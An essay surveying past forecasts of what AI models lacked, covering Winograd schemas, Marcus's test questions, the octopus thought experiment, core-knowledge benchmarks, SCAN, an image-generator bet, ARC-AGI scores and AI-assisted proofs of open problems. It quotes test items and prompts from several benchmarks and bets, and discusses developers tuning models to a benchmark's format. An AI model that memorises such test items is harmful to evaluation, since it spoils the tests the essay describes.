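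Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is a more serious worry for GPT-3. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training data, although in a different format from the test. The model scored only 2.6% lower on the sentences without this overlap, so memorization can explain at most a small part of its result. Kocijan and colleagues also acknowledge that Elazar's criticisms concerned systems with extra training on pronoun questions, and that they do not apply to later models that learned only by predicting text.

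Davis and his co-authors still did not think that such models had common sense. They wrote that the schemas hardly cover crafts, farming or what one person believes about another's beliefs, and that models which chose the right noun often could not pick the right explanation. They suggested testing AI with longer, harder tasks that models could not yet do, such as reading a whole document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new job from spoken or written instructions. Current models routinely do both.

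### Marcus's questions for GPT-2 and GPT-3

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another co-author of that history, preferred to test models with short stories of his own. In January 2020 he published an essay about GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. He called the model an enormous experiment on John Locke's idea that the mind starts as a blank slate, and said the experiment had so far failed. He wrote that GPT-2 had no real sense of time, place or causality, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. He later said the missing ingredient was cognitive models of the world.

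Marcus tested GPT-2 by having it finish sentences he had begun. When he described two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. It also wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, and that a few drops of beer were left after a water bottle broke and all the water came out.

In *My Bet* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander gave nine of Marcus's openings to a newer version of GPT-3. He counted between five and seven good answers, depending on how strictly he marked. The model now gave three as the number of trophies and German as the language of the person from Hamburg. Alexander also tried similar questions that Marcus had not published, to check that OpenAI had not just patched the famous ones.

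The questions may have caused some of the remaining errors. Both models continued a sentence about growing up in Trenton, New Jersey, with a claim that the speaker was fluent in Spanish. Alexander pointed out that Americans seldom say they are fluent in English, so Spanish is a reasonable guess at what such a person would write next. When he asked directly what first language someone from Trenton would likely have, the model's answer was English.

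In August 2020 Marcus and Davis published an article in MIT Technology Review that tested the original GPT-3 on harder questions than Marcus had used before. Given a story in which a person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. Asked how to get a wide dining table through a doorway, it proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw. In another story, it had a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model's understanding of the world was often seriously wrong.

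Alexander gave six of these stories to the newer GPT-3 and awarded it 4.5 points. In its answers, the drinker took a sip to find out whether the grape juice had spoiled the taste, and the table's legs were removed to get it through the door. The lawyer still wore the bathing suit, but the answer included a note that this was not normal court attire and a suggestion for how to explain it to the judge. Alexander gave that answer half a point.

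GPT-3 has roughly a hundred times as many weights as GPT-2 and learned by the same basic method, so the first round of improvement owed a lot to scaling. Alexander called the newer GPT-3 bigger, but the second round probably had another cause, since OpenAI had also begun to train its models to follow instructions and produce answers that people rated highly. That training would help with questions where a model has to identify the prompt as a test. Nobody had added a separate component for modelling the world.

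These results are weaker evidence than a proper benchmark. There were only 15 questions, and Alexander marked them himself while he had a bet with a reader about how quickly image generators would improve. Marcus and Davis had published the questions because the older models failed them. Since a model picks its words partly at random, those same models would sometimes have got such a question right on a second attempt. Luck alone is unlikely to produce about ten good answers out of 15, though, and later models have kept improving. Current chatbots correctly answer the questions about the trophies, the juice and the table.

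Marcus replied that the underlying problem remained. He offered to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning. Alexander declined because he expected the same result. They disagreed about what models lacked, but the bet would not have tested that disagreement. A tester who can keep trying new questions until one goes wrong will find mistakes in nearly any system or person.

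Alexander also put some of Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against 63% for GPT-3. One child is a very small sample, but she got about a quarter of the questions wrong despite having a body, five years of experience and presumably whatever innate knowledge people have. Failing these questions therefore cannot by itself show that one of those things is missing.

To make his view testable, Alexander gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. Such a model might, for example, beat a ten-year-old on these questions. He gave only a 40% chance that current methods, with additions such as sensors and longer prompts, would lead to the first widely accepted AGI without a further big change of approach.

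### The octopus

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* that no amount of additional text would help. They imagined two people on separate desert islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and pretend to be one of the islanders.

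The octopus handles small talk without trouble. Then the other islander invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks how well it works. The octopus does not know what a coconut or a rope is, so it can only say something like "Cool idea, great job!" Later, when a bear attacks and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help at all. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus lacks grounding. They defined meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, and concluded that a system trained only on words has no way to learn meaning.

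They also tried the idea on a real model, GPT-2, which gave no usable advice about the bear. In an appendix they asked it to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed that too. They wrote that such a problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any pure language model.

The claim that arithmetic needs grounding is unusually easy to check, and it was shown to be wrong almost immediately. OpenAI published its GPT-3 results in May 2020, some weeks before Bender and Koller presented their paper at a conference. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and three-digit numbers with about 80%. It was a pure language model in Bender and Koller's sense, so it had no grounding, and it differed from GPT-2 mainly in scale. Later models that follow instructions also give sensible advice about bears.

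Bender and Koller argue that when a model appears to succeed, the reader is supplying the meaning. The islander feels understood by "Cool idea, great job!" because she interprets it generously. This explains small talk well, but "eight" is the correct answer to their sum regardless of who reads it. Their definition of meaning is harder to attack, since no amount of good performance would show that a model satisfies it. For the same reason, the definition can't be used to predict what a model will be able to do.

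The thought experiment also makes the octopus's task harder than a language model's. The octopus hears only two people chatting, while a language model is trained on engineering manuals, physics textbooks and advice for hikers about bears, in which many people describe the same objects in different ways. Bender and Koller may still be right about a device so new that nothing in the model's training text resembles it. Their coconut catapult was less new than it looked, because catapults, coconuts and ropes all appear in ordinary writing.

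### LeCun's table

In the January 2022 interview, LeCun described an object resting on a table. Everyone knows that if somebody pushes the table, the object will move with it. LeCun told Fridman, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He concluded that a model trained on text would never learn it, even one as powerful as a "GPT 5000".

LeCun thinks babies learn how the world works mostly by watching, since they can hardly act on it in their first months, and that basic facts about objects are simple enough to learn this way. So he did not quite see a body as what machines were missing. In the same interview he proposed training machines to predict what happens next in videos, which he thought would give them some physical common sense. He was less sure whether a machine would have to act in the world to learn what its actions cause, and said it might learn this from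 watching others.

The prediction specified an ability, a type of system and a test that takes a few seconds, and it was proved wrong before the end of the year. GPT-3.5, the text-only model behind the first version of ChatGPT in November 2022, could correctly answer that the object would move with the table. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, pointed out in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that GPT-4 handled this kind of question easily. GPT-4 can also take images as input, so GPT-3.5 is the fairer test of LeCun's prediction. GPT-3.5 was larger than the models of a few years before and was trained on more text, and OpenAI had also trained it with instructions and human ratings.

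Contamination probably doesn't explain either model's answer, because OpenAI said that most of the training text for both ended in September 2021, four months before the interview. Later models may have learned the answer from transcripts of the interview, which are now on the internet and contain a clear explanation of why the object moves. Repeating the test would need a new arrangement, such as a mug on a tray on a trolley.

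LeCun was wrong to infer that text contained no information about the rule, though he may well have been right that hardly anyone had stated it. People write about knocking a table and spilling the wine, or wheeling a patient's bed down a corridor with the drip attached. A model predicts the next word in thousands of such stories better if it has learned the rule behind them, even if no sentence states it.

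He repeated the general argument in March 2024 on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Asked whether a system could build a model of the world by predicting words, he answered "most probably no". He said that language carries too little information, and that a training set contains much less data as text than a young child takes in through the eyes. Fridman suggested that text is already highly compressed, so it may contain more knowledge per byte than video. He also said that if he had applied LeCun's reasoning a few years earlier, he would not have predicted the success of language models. LeCun agreed that the effect of scaling them up had been surprising, but said that people are fooled by their fluency.

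His position on physical examples had become narrower by then. In *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, he says there are probably more complex scenarios that a language model has never encountered, and that it may be unable to tell whether they are possible. This is much more plausible than the claim about the table, but it is a new prediction, and nobody can score it until somebody writes down the scenarios. Whether it proves right or wrong, we would learn little about robots, because knowing that a mug will move with a table is very different from being able to carry both.

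### What text carries about the senses

The questions above test whether a model can answer correctly. Other researchers have measured how much of the structure of human perception a model can learn from words, which gives a better idea of the limits.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested whether language models represent colours in a way that matches how they look. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers. The researchers measured the distances between the lists for colour words and compared them with the distances between the same colours in CIELAB, a three-dimensional map on which colours that look alike lie close together. The two sets of distances corresponded significantly, although the models had learned about colours only from text. The match was better for warm colours such as red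 and yellow than for cool ones.

Raja Marjieh and colleagues later tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on six kinds of sensory judgement, covering pitch, loudness, colour, taste, the sounds of consonants and timbre, which is what makes a violin sound different from a flute. They described pairs of stimuli in words or numbers, such as the six-character codes that web designers use for colours, and asked how similar the two stimuli were. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's ratings for all six. The researchers could use the models' ratings to reconstruct the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart sound alike. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, was not clearly better at colour.

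Some of this may be easier than it sounds, because a model could work out part of the answer by arithmetic. A colour code states how much red, green and blue a colour contains, and a note an octave higher has twice the frequency. Musicians and scientists have also written at length about both subjects. The experiments refute the idea that text contains nothing about the senses, but they covered the sensory subjects people have written about most.

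Qihui Xu and colleagues studied a much wider range of concepts in a 2025 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, using people's ratings of about 4,400 words. Some ratings had little to do with the senses, such as how pleasant a thing is. Others recorded how strongly people experience a thing through sight, smell or another sense, or how much they use their hands, mouth or feet to interact with it. The researchers asked several language models for the same ratings and compared the patterns.

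The models agreed with people most on ratings that did not involve the senses or movement, less on sensory ratings, and least on ratings about movement. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on the visual ratings. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in more than image training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of images, but the improvement was where we would expect it if the missing-ingredient argument were right.

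This is the best evidence for Dreyfus and LeCun, though it supports a more modest claim than either made. Experience of the world seems to add something that text conveys poorly, especially about movement. Forecasters would have been right to predict that text models would be weaker on how objects feel and how to handle them than on what they are for, but wrong to predict that the models would know nothing about feel or handling.

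### Core knowledge in models that can see

Several research groups have found that models with image input do not perform well on the things infants learn by looking, which suggests that models were missing more than the senses. Psychologists use the term core knowledge for the basic understanding of objects, space, number and other people that children show very early, such as knowing that a hidden toy still exists.

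Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested 230 models that accept images. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities, ordered by when children acquire them, following Piaget. For example, to test whether a model knows that hidden objects persist, they showed videos of somebody hiding a ball under one of several cups and moving the cups around. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the abilities, roughly from earliest to latest acquired.

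| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 | InternVL3-78B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects persist | 88 | 53 | 57 | 64 |
| Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 | 52 |
| Seeing from another's viewpoint | 92 | 43 | 55 | 71 |
| Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 88 | 34 |
| Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 | 91 |
| Average of all 12 | 87 | 69 | 75 | 65 |

GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fit the sceptics' description because they match or beat people on intentions and tools but do badly on abilities that a small child has. InternVL3, an open model from China, is much better than GPT-4o at taking another person's viewpoint but much worse at understanding intentions. The order in which people learn abilities is therefore a poor guide to what a particular model will do badly on, even among models that all fall short of people.

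Size did not seem to help much. Li and colleagues plotted scores against the number of weights and found that seven of the nine earlier abilities improved significantly less with size than the later ones did, and that viewpoint-taking got worse. Training a model to reason step by step made no significant difference to 10 of the 12 abilities.

They also checked whether correct answers came from understanding or from familiar patterns. For 45 questions, they made an altered version that looks similar but has the opposite answer. In one original, a bridge only appears to get narrower because it stretches into the distance. A model that understands perspective should get both versions right. Most models did better than chance on both versions, but almost none did equally well on them. Some of the largest, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and worse than chance on the altered versions.

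These are good reasons to doubt that image input and more weights are enough by themselves, but they don't show that training cannot fix the problem. The open models in the study had between 1 billion and 110 billion weights and came from many developers who used different data, so a trend across them reflects those other differences as well as size. The newest dated from early 2025. When the researchers added a short description of the relevant concept to the prompt, accuracy rose by over 6%, more than with any other prompt they tried. The models had apparently learned some relevant information that they did not use without the description.

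Three of the same researchers are fairly hopeful in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child* (Luo, Li and Deng, 2025). They say that models have scaled up without developing as a child does. A child builds complex skills on simple ones, which she has too early to have learned through language. The researchers think models are unreliable because they acquired the complex skills without this foundation. But they find nothing in the design of current models that would prevent them from acquiring it, and they propose to supply it with large amounts of artificial training data based on psychologists' experiments. If that works, the forecast that scaling alone would not be enough will have been right, but models will have acquired the simple skills without going through a childhood.

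Newer models were still well behind people at the start of 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contains 388 visual puzzles that need very little language, based on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. Some involve following a tangled line to its end or finding the one shape that differs from the rest. Adults got 94.1% right. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7%, and in a pilot study it was about 20% behind six-year-olds. On the line-following puzzles, Gemini scored 13%, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 90% for adults.

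So the tests cannot all have been too easy, as critics said the Winograd schemas were. Chen and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro scored 92.8% on a set of college-level questions with pictures, but they are suspicious of such scores. They cite an earlier finding that a model could get 42.9% on the same set without seeing the pictures. Their own puzzles leave much less room for that kind of shortcut.

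The puzzles may be difficult partly because models have to answer in words. A child can follow a tangled line with her finger without describing it. Chen and colleagues therefore adapted 280 of the puzzles so that a model could draw its answer on the picture. Image generators showed promising gains in following lines and spotting small differences but were still unreliable.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all replaced the models in that study with stronger ones, so its scores reflect the models available at the end of 2025 and don't show the limits of later systems. But researchers have continued to report this type of failure. In March 2026, *Vision Language Models Cannot Reason About Physical Transformation* reported the finding in its title. In September 2026, *Training Object Permanence in World Models* still described failures of core knowledge as systematic, and argued that they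 make such models unreliable for judging whether other systems understand physics.

That second paper also offers a way to find out what is missing. It provides a large collection of three-dimensional training scenes about hidden and solid objects, modelled on cognitive science experiments. A system trained on these scenes watches objects without ever touching one. If it could then keep track of a hidden ball in settings quite unlike those in its training, that would show that what was missing was the right things to watch. This result would be closer to what LeCun proposed in 2022 than to anything in Dreyfus.

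## Past predictions about combining parts and solving unfamiliar problems

Compositionality is the ability to understand or build new wholes from known parts and the relations between them. A model that lacks it may correctly answer many questions about mugs, trays and trolleys separately but fail on a question about a mug on a tray on a trolley. Critics of neural networks have argued for decades that networks lack this ability, which people have.

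The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known version of the argument in 1988. They observed that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also being able to understand "the girl loves John". They thought this was because thoughts have parts, as sentences have words, and the mind can put the same parts in different positions. The neural networks of the 1980s learned associations between simple units. A trainer could teach such a network the first sentence without the second, and nothing about its design would make that surprising.

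Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a trainer could teach a network both sentences, but said this would not explain why the two abilities always go together in people. If a network combined parts reliably, they were ready to conclude that it was a symbol-manipulating system made of unusual components. Their theory was therefore compatible with either success or failure, so it was useless as a forecast until somebody proposed a test.

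### The SCAN test

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni proposed a test called SCAN in 2018. It has about 21,000 commands in simple English, and a network has to translate each into a sequence of actions. "Jump twice", for example, becomes JUMP JUMP. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random into a training set and a test set, their networks translated more than 99% of the test commands correctly.

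In a harder split, the training data included "jump" only by itself, along with thousands of commands that combined "walk", "run" and "look" with words such as "twice" and "and". The test commands were the missing combinations, such as "jump twice". A person who learns a new verb can combine it with familiar words at once, but the best network got only about 1% right. On commands that required longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was about 21%.

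The comparison with people was not quite fair, because these networks started from random weights and had never seen any language except SCAN. In 2022 Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google gave the long commands to a large pretrained OpenAI model, with 14 worked examples in the prompt. The model translated 16% of the commands correctly when the examples showed ordinary step-by-step reasoning, and more than 99% when they showed how to break a command into smaller ones and translate those in order.

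In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported in *Nature* that a small network could learn to do this through practice. They trained it on a long series of tiny invented languages. In each one, the network saw a few examples, which might show that one made-up word meant a red dot and another meant "repeat three times", and then had to interpret new combinations. The meanings changed with every language, so memorizing them didn't help. People given a similar task got about 81% right, and the network did about as well and made similar mistakes. A network trained this way on SCAN made errors on less than 1% of the commands with the new verb, but it still failed completely on longer sequences.

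The 2018 result described the networks Lake and Baroni had tested well. But their later network had a standard design with no built-in rules for handling symbols, and its success refutes the claim that a network needs such built-in rules to combine parts as people do, at least in small artificial languages. The network may have learned such rules during training, as a follower of Fodor and Pylyshyn could argue, but that gives a forecaster no reason to expect networks to fail.

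### A bet about five pictures

Scott Alexander and a reader, Vitor, made a bet about compositionality in image generators. OpenAI had just released DALL-E 2, which usually drew the things a prompt mentioned but often got the relations between them wrong. If the prompt described an astronaut and a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these errors, perhaps after a few months of research. Vitor thought that DALL-E 2 lacked "an actual internal world model" and that a real solution might require general intelligence.

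They agreed on a stake of $100 and five pictures, which Alexander listed on his blog, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder, and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat.
3. As digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail.
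4. As a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. As pixel art, a farmer inside a cathedral with a red basketball in his hands.

On 1 June 2025, Alexander would choose the best image generator available and make ten images for each of the five prompts. He would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was correct in every detail. The writer Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

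Alexander declared victory after three months, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen would not draw people, so he asked for robots instead, and he judged the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball correct. Surge AI, a company that pays people to evaluate AI output, asked ten of its workers to check. Most accepted the cat picture. They split evenly on the best llama picture, in which the bell looked more like a globe. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

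The full record below comes from Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

| Date | Image generator | Score | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3/5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1/5 | Surge AI (independent) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2/5 | Surge AI (independent) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3/5 | Alexander |
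| 1 June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5/5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern (independent) |

Vitor clearly lost, since GPT-4o got all five right on its first attempts. But Alexander's guess of a few months was also wrong, as was a prediction market that gave a 62% chance of a win by the end of 2023. The gap between Alexander's marks and Surge AI's in 2022 shows why a forecaster should not be the judge, since people who expect a red basketball may see one where others see an orange ball.

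Alexander was more accurate about the cause. DALL-E 2 relied heavily on a compressed summary of the prompt, which could record that a picture involved lipstick, a fox and an astronaut without recording who wore what. Imagen read the prompt with a much larger language model, and OpenAI built GPT-4o's image generator into the language model itself. Better handling of language seems to have mattered a lot, so the result isn't evidence that scaling alone was enough. Nobody can judge Vitor's claim about a world model, because he and Alexander never agreed on how to tell whether an image generator had one.

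### Marcus's reply

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on pictures made to resemble them. He argued that even without such training, success on a few examples does not establish a general ability.

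Marcus then wrote a new prompt asking GPT-4o for a stage with five characters in a set order: a person with one arm, a dog with five legs, a three-headed bear, a child carrying a donkey, and a doctor holding a bicycle with no wheels. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel. The model also did badly at finding the mistakes in its own pictures, and Marcus found further failures when he asked for pictures with labelled parts.

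These are fair tests, and in one respect they are harder than the original five. Almost every photograph of a bicycle shows two wheels, so a generator has to follow the prompt even though it conflicts with nearly all the bicycles in its training data. Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. That prompt was not part of the bet, so the success is evidence against memorization as the whole explanation.

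GPT-4o could not get every detail right when Alexander asked it for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a raven on its shoulder, a key in the raven's mouth and a newspaper with a particular headline. He compared this to a person having to remember a long list of instructions after hearing it once. He expected the problem to go away once models could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue. Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025, does something similar. It reasons about a complicated prompt and makes trial images before the final one.

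Marcus had found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. He predicted that, because of limits inherent in language models, such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The prediction has another year to run. He gave a date and a type of system but, as with the bet he offered on GPT-4, did not specify how often the system has to fail. Someone could measure the failure rate by writing 100 new prompts after a model's release, having independent judges mark the pictures, and giving the same prompts to human illustrators.

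### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet had a more general objection to judging intelligence by success at known tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, published in 2019, he argued that developers can buy almost any amount of skill with enough training data or enough built-in rules. He therefore defined intelligence as efficiency at acquiring new skills. Without its weights and technical details, his formula comes to this:

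intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing ÷ (priors + experience)]

The difficulty depends on how far the task goes beyond what the learner has already seen. If two players reach the same level at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. A player who started with a book of expert strategies would also get less credit, because the book counts as a prior.

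Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to measure this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the second grid in each pair might be a copy of the first with all the enclosed spaces filled in yellow. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right. Each puzzle has its own rule and assumes only core knowledge, such as what counts as an object and how to count a few of them. Chollet wanted people and machines to start with similar prior knowledge so that their results would be comparable.

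In 2024 he helped launch ARC Prize, a contest meant to test whether AGI needs new ideas. The contest scores below come from ARC Prize (2024), ARC Prize's account of the 2025 contest, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). Most scores for 2026 models come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Test | Date | System | Score |
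|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, most expensive run | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Best contest entry, at $0.20 a puzzle | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2026 | Best contest entry | 91.25% |
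| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, for $26,000 in total | 62.7% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra with reasoning kept between moves, for $19,000 | 99.9% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra with reasoning kept between moves | 100% |

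Chollet had argued that scaling up pretraining would not solve ARC-AGI-1, because a language model mostly retrieves and applies patterns it has already learned. Early results supported him. GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far larger effort, reached only 5%. OpenAI then trained o3 with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and Chollet acknowledged that it could adapt to new tasks. The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 is imperfect because o3 had also trained on public ARC puzzles, but it comes close to an example of a system succeeding because developers added what a critic said was missing. Anyone who had expected that gap to keep success far away would have been surprised within months.

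ARC-AGI-1 scored answers on accuracy, regardless of cost. ARC Prize later estimated that o3's best run might have cost $30,000 a puzzle, while paying a person would have cost about $5 a puzzle. By Chollet's definition, such a run was weak evidence of intelligence. Solim LeGris and colleagues at New York University found that an average person solved about 64% of the puzzles in one public set, although almost every puzzle was solved by at least one person.

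ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles and reports of cost beside each score. The designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts, so people as a group could solve all of them, but the average participant got about 60%. The winning entry in 2026, by Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. Whether that counts as better than humans depends on whether the comparison is with the average participant or the whole group. Faisal also reports that a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on a public version. That is more than the best contest entry had scored on the private puzzles a year earlier, which suggests that solving the puzzles never required training on an enormous amount of text.

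In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the static grids with small games in ARC-AGI-3. Players have to work out the rules and even the goal by experimenting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best sets the human baseline. If that person needs *h* actions to finish a level and the AI needs *a*, the AI scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 1. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1%.

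Under this formula, a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model solved few games. A model that finished every level with 3.6 times as many actions as the baseline would score just under 8%, yet Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, took GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to mean that it solved fewer than one in ten games. Most people would score below 100%, since the baseline player did better than eight of the ten. The formula counts only actions, so a model can use any amount of computation between them without losing points. The test therefore measures how efficiently a model uses experience, but not how efficiently it uses computing power.

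Part of the early gap came from how ARC Prize ran the models. Its standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every move, as if a person playing a game kept forgetting why they had made each move. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the same model scored 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and summarize older material. Chollet accepted such settings as fair if they are available to every customer and were not designed for the test. He still rejected software that contains knowledge of the games, with good reason. Using a hand-made setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the setup's designers knew and zero on an unfamiliar one.

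Some evidence also suggests that developers prepared their models for this kind of puzzle. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional game before its first move, but did worse than its predecessor on another game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Lake and Baroni saw a similar pattern in 2018 in far less capable models. Evidence from one private benchmark isn't conclusive, and later models have done much better than Opus 5 on the official ARC-AGI-3 games, where GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

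ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas as well as using known ones. Mathematics already has many such tasks.

### Proofs of open problems

Open problems are a good way to check the claim that language models only recombine what they have read, because the proof of an unsolved problem cannot have appeared in a model's training data, while a test question may have. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the most famous version of this claim when they called language models "stochastic parrots", which stitch together pieces of text according to how often they occur together, without reference to meaning. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes*, written when OpenAI's models had begun to solve well-known problems, describes a more careful version, which Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind put as "LLMs can't jump." On this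 view, AI can find results by combining insights from across the literature but cannot make a truly new leap.

OpenAI's first group of ten results, announced around the start of August 2026, included only problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade. Each solution cost less than $2,000, but OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had paid to attempt (Willison, 2026).

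OpenAI's next release, on October 6, was much larger, with 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of results. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), a single model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, and used an average of three hours of computing per solution. So it failed on most of them, but it solved some that specialists had worked on for their whole careers.

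One of these was the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for many optimization problems, improving even slightly on the approximate answers that standard methods give is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quotes her reaction in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She said the proof read like the work of someone on psychedelics and cited earlier results without explaining why they applied, but also that it contained a completely new construction. A computer had checked the proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a program to verify every step.

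The same release included a large step towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeta function, which is closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. Under the hypothesis, all the important zeros of this function lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved that they lie within a fixed distance of that line. On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof that they lie exactly on it. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that the proof runs to about 17 million lines of Lean and that two independent groups confirmed it the next day.

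In a statement reproduced by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he had Claude work with him on combining two quite different ideas in a simplified setting, then found the right place to apply them to the real problem. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. The proof is therefore weaker evidence about what a model can do unaided than the October results, which mostly came from a single prompt.

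Whether these proofs refute the claim about recombination depends on what counts as a part. If the parts are words, the claim is true, but it is also true of everyone who writes. If they are whole passages or arguments, the claim is false, because no text contained a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for a model to copy. If they are mathematical ideas, the answer depends on the proof. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, saw many familiar ideas in OpenAI's work on the zeta function, and thought other people had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. His first impression of the full Riemann proof, however, was that it was completely different.

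Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that networks could reliably combine known parts in new ways, so even recombining familiar ideas is a problem for their view. People who now say that models merely recombine ideas are conceding that ability. Zahavy's claim is the one most worth refining. He or someone who agrees with him could specify in advance what would count as a jump, such as a new concept that mathematicians then adopt for their own problems.

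The forecasts of dates were poor. In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that the Riemann hypothesis would probably require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that he had more recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI's help. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, gave only a 10% chance that any further Millennium Prize problem (the Riemann hypothesis is one) would be solved by the end of the year. The hypothesis had gone unproved for 167 years, so it was natural to expect it to be among the last problems solved.

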